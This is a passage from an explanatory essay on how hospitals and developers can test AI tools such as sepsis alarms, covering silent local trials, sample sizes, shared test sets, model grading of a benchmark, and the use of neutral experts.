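Published studies are likely to miss hospitals that considered an alarm and decided against it, because a hospital that rejects a product after a month's trial has little reason to write a paper about it. A register in which hospitals recorded each trial, its results and their decision would show how often poor results stop a purchase. Researchers could also give some hospitals, chosen at random, an independent test report alongside the developer's, and compare what they buy with what the other hospitals buy.

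### Local trials

Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals test the alarm on their own patients, which is the most direct remedy for differences in test data. Dutta and colleagues did this before the hospitals had considered using the alarm. The software stored a score for every patient every 15 minutes, but clinicians did not see the scores.

The silence matters because an alarm can change the records that researchers later use to judge it. Suppose it sounds for a patient who has no infection but whose kidneys are failing for another reason. A cautious physician orders a culture and antibiotics. Under Sepsis-3, those orders count as a suspected infection, so the patient now meets the definition of sepsis and the false alarm is recorded as correct. Wong and colleagues tested an alarm that was already in use and acknowledge this may have inflated its measured accuracy, though the hospitals'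 sepsis rates did not change.

Many hospitals use predictive models without testing them locally. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias.

Some hospitals are too small to measure a sepsis alarm's sensitivity precisely in a trial. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 370 septic patients, or 7,400 admissions if one in 20 involves sepsis. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would see 50 cases, and if the alarm caught 30 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. A small hospital can still use a silent trial to count how often the alarm would sound, which takes only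 a few weeks and may be what its nurses most want to know.

### Shared tests and shared experts

If a developer and a deployer use the same test set, differences in test data cannot explain their disagreements. Kelly and colleagues offer a useful example of how to design one. They published 112 of their 544 questions so that anyone can see what the test is like, and kept the other 432 private so that developers cannot train on the answers. But Google runs the test and used one of its own models to grade the answers. The researchers had a rival's model, Claude Fable 5.2, review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. This suggests that the grader was not too harsh, but it does not show whether the grader passed answers that it should have failed.

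A single national test set would work less well for sepsis. The four health systems needed settings ranging from 14 to 37 to catch the same share of cases, so an average result would have misled most of them. Privacy rules also make patient records hard to share. Wong and colleagues avoided both problems by having each site apply the same definition of sepsis and the same analysis to its own patients, then pooling only the results. Developers and customers could do the same if they agreed on the method before anyone saw a score.

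To agree on a method, developers and deployers need people who understand both the software and the ward. NIST suggests that subject matter experts work with product and deployment teams. In the Epic case, a sepsis specialist trusted by both sides could have settled before the test which definition to use, when sepsis begins, and whether an alarm counts if treatment has already started. The specialist could then have asked the nurses how many false alarms they would accept for each case caught early, and had the developer report results at the matching alarm threshold. This would probably have prevented much of the argument in 2021. However, experts disagree about borderline cases, and one paid by the developer may gradually adopt its view.

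Experts could have helped with part of the Pentagon dispute as well. Military and AI specialists could test how often Claude misidentifies a target under realistic conditions and compare its record with that of trained soldiers, which would give both sides better evidence about autonomous weapons. They could help much less with mass surveillance, because Anthropic's objection to it doesn't depend on how well Claude would do it.
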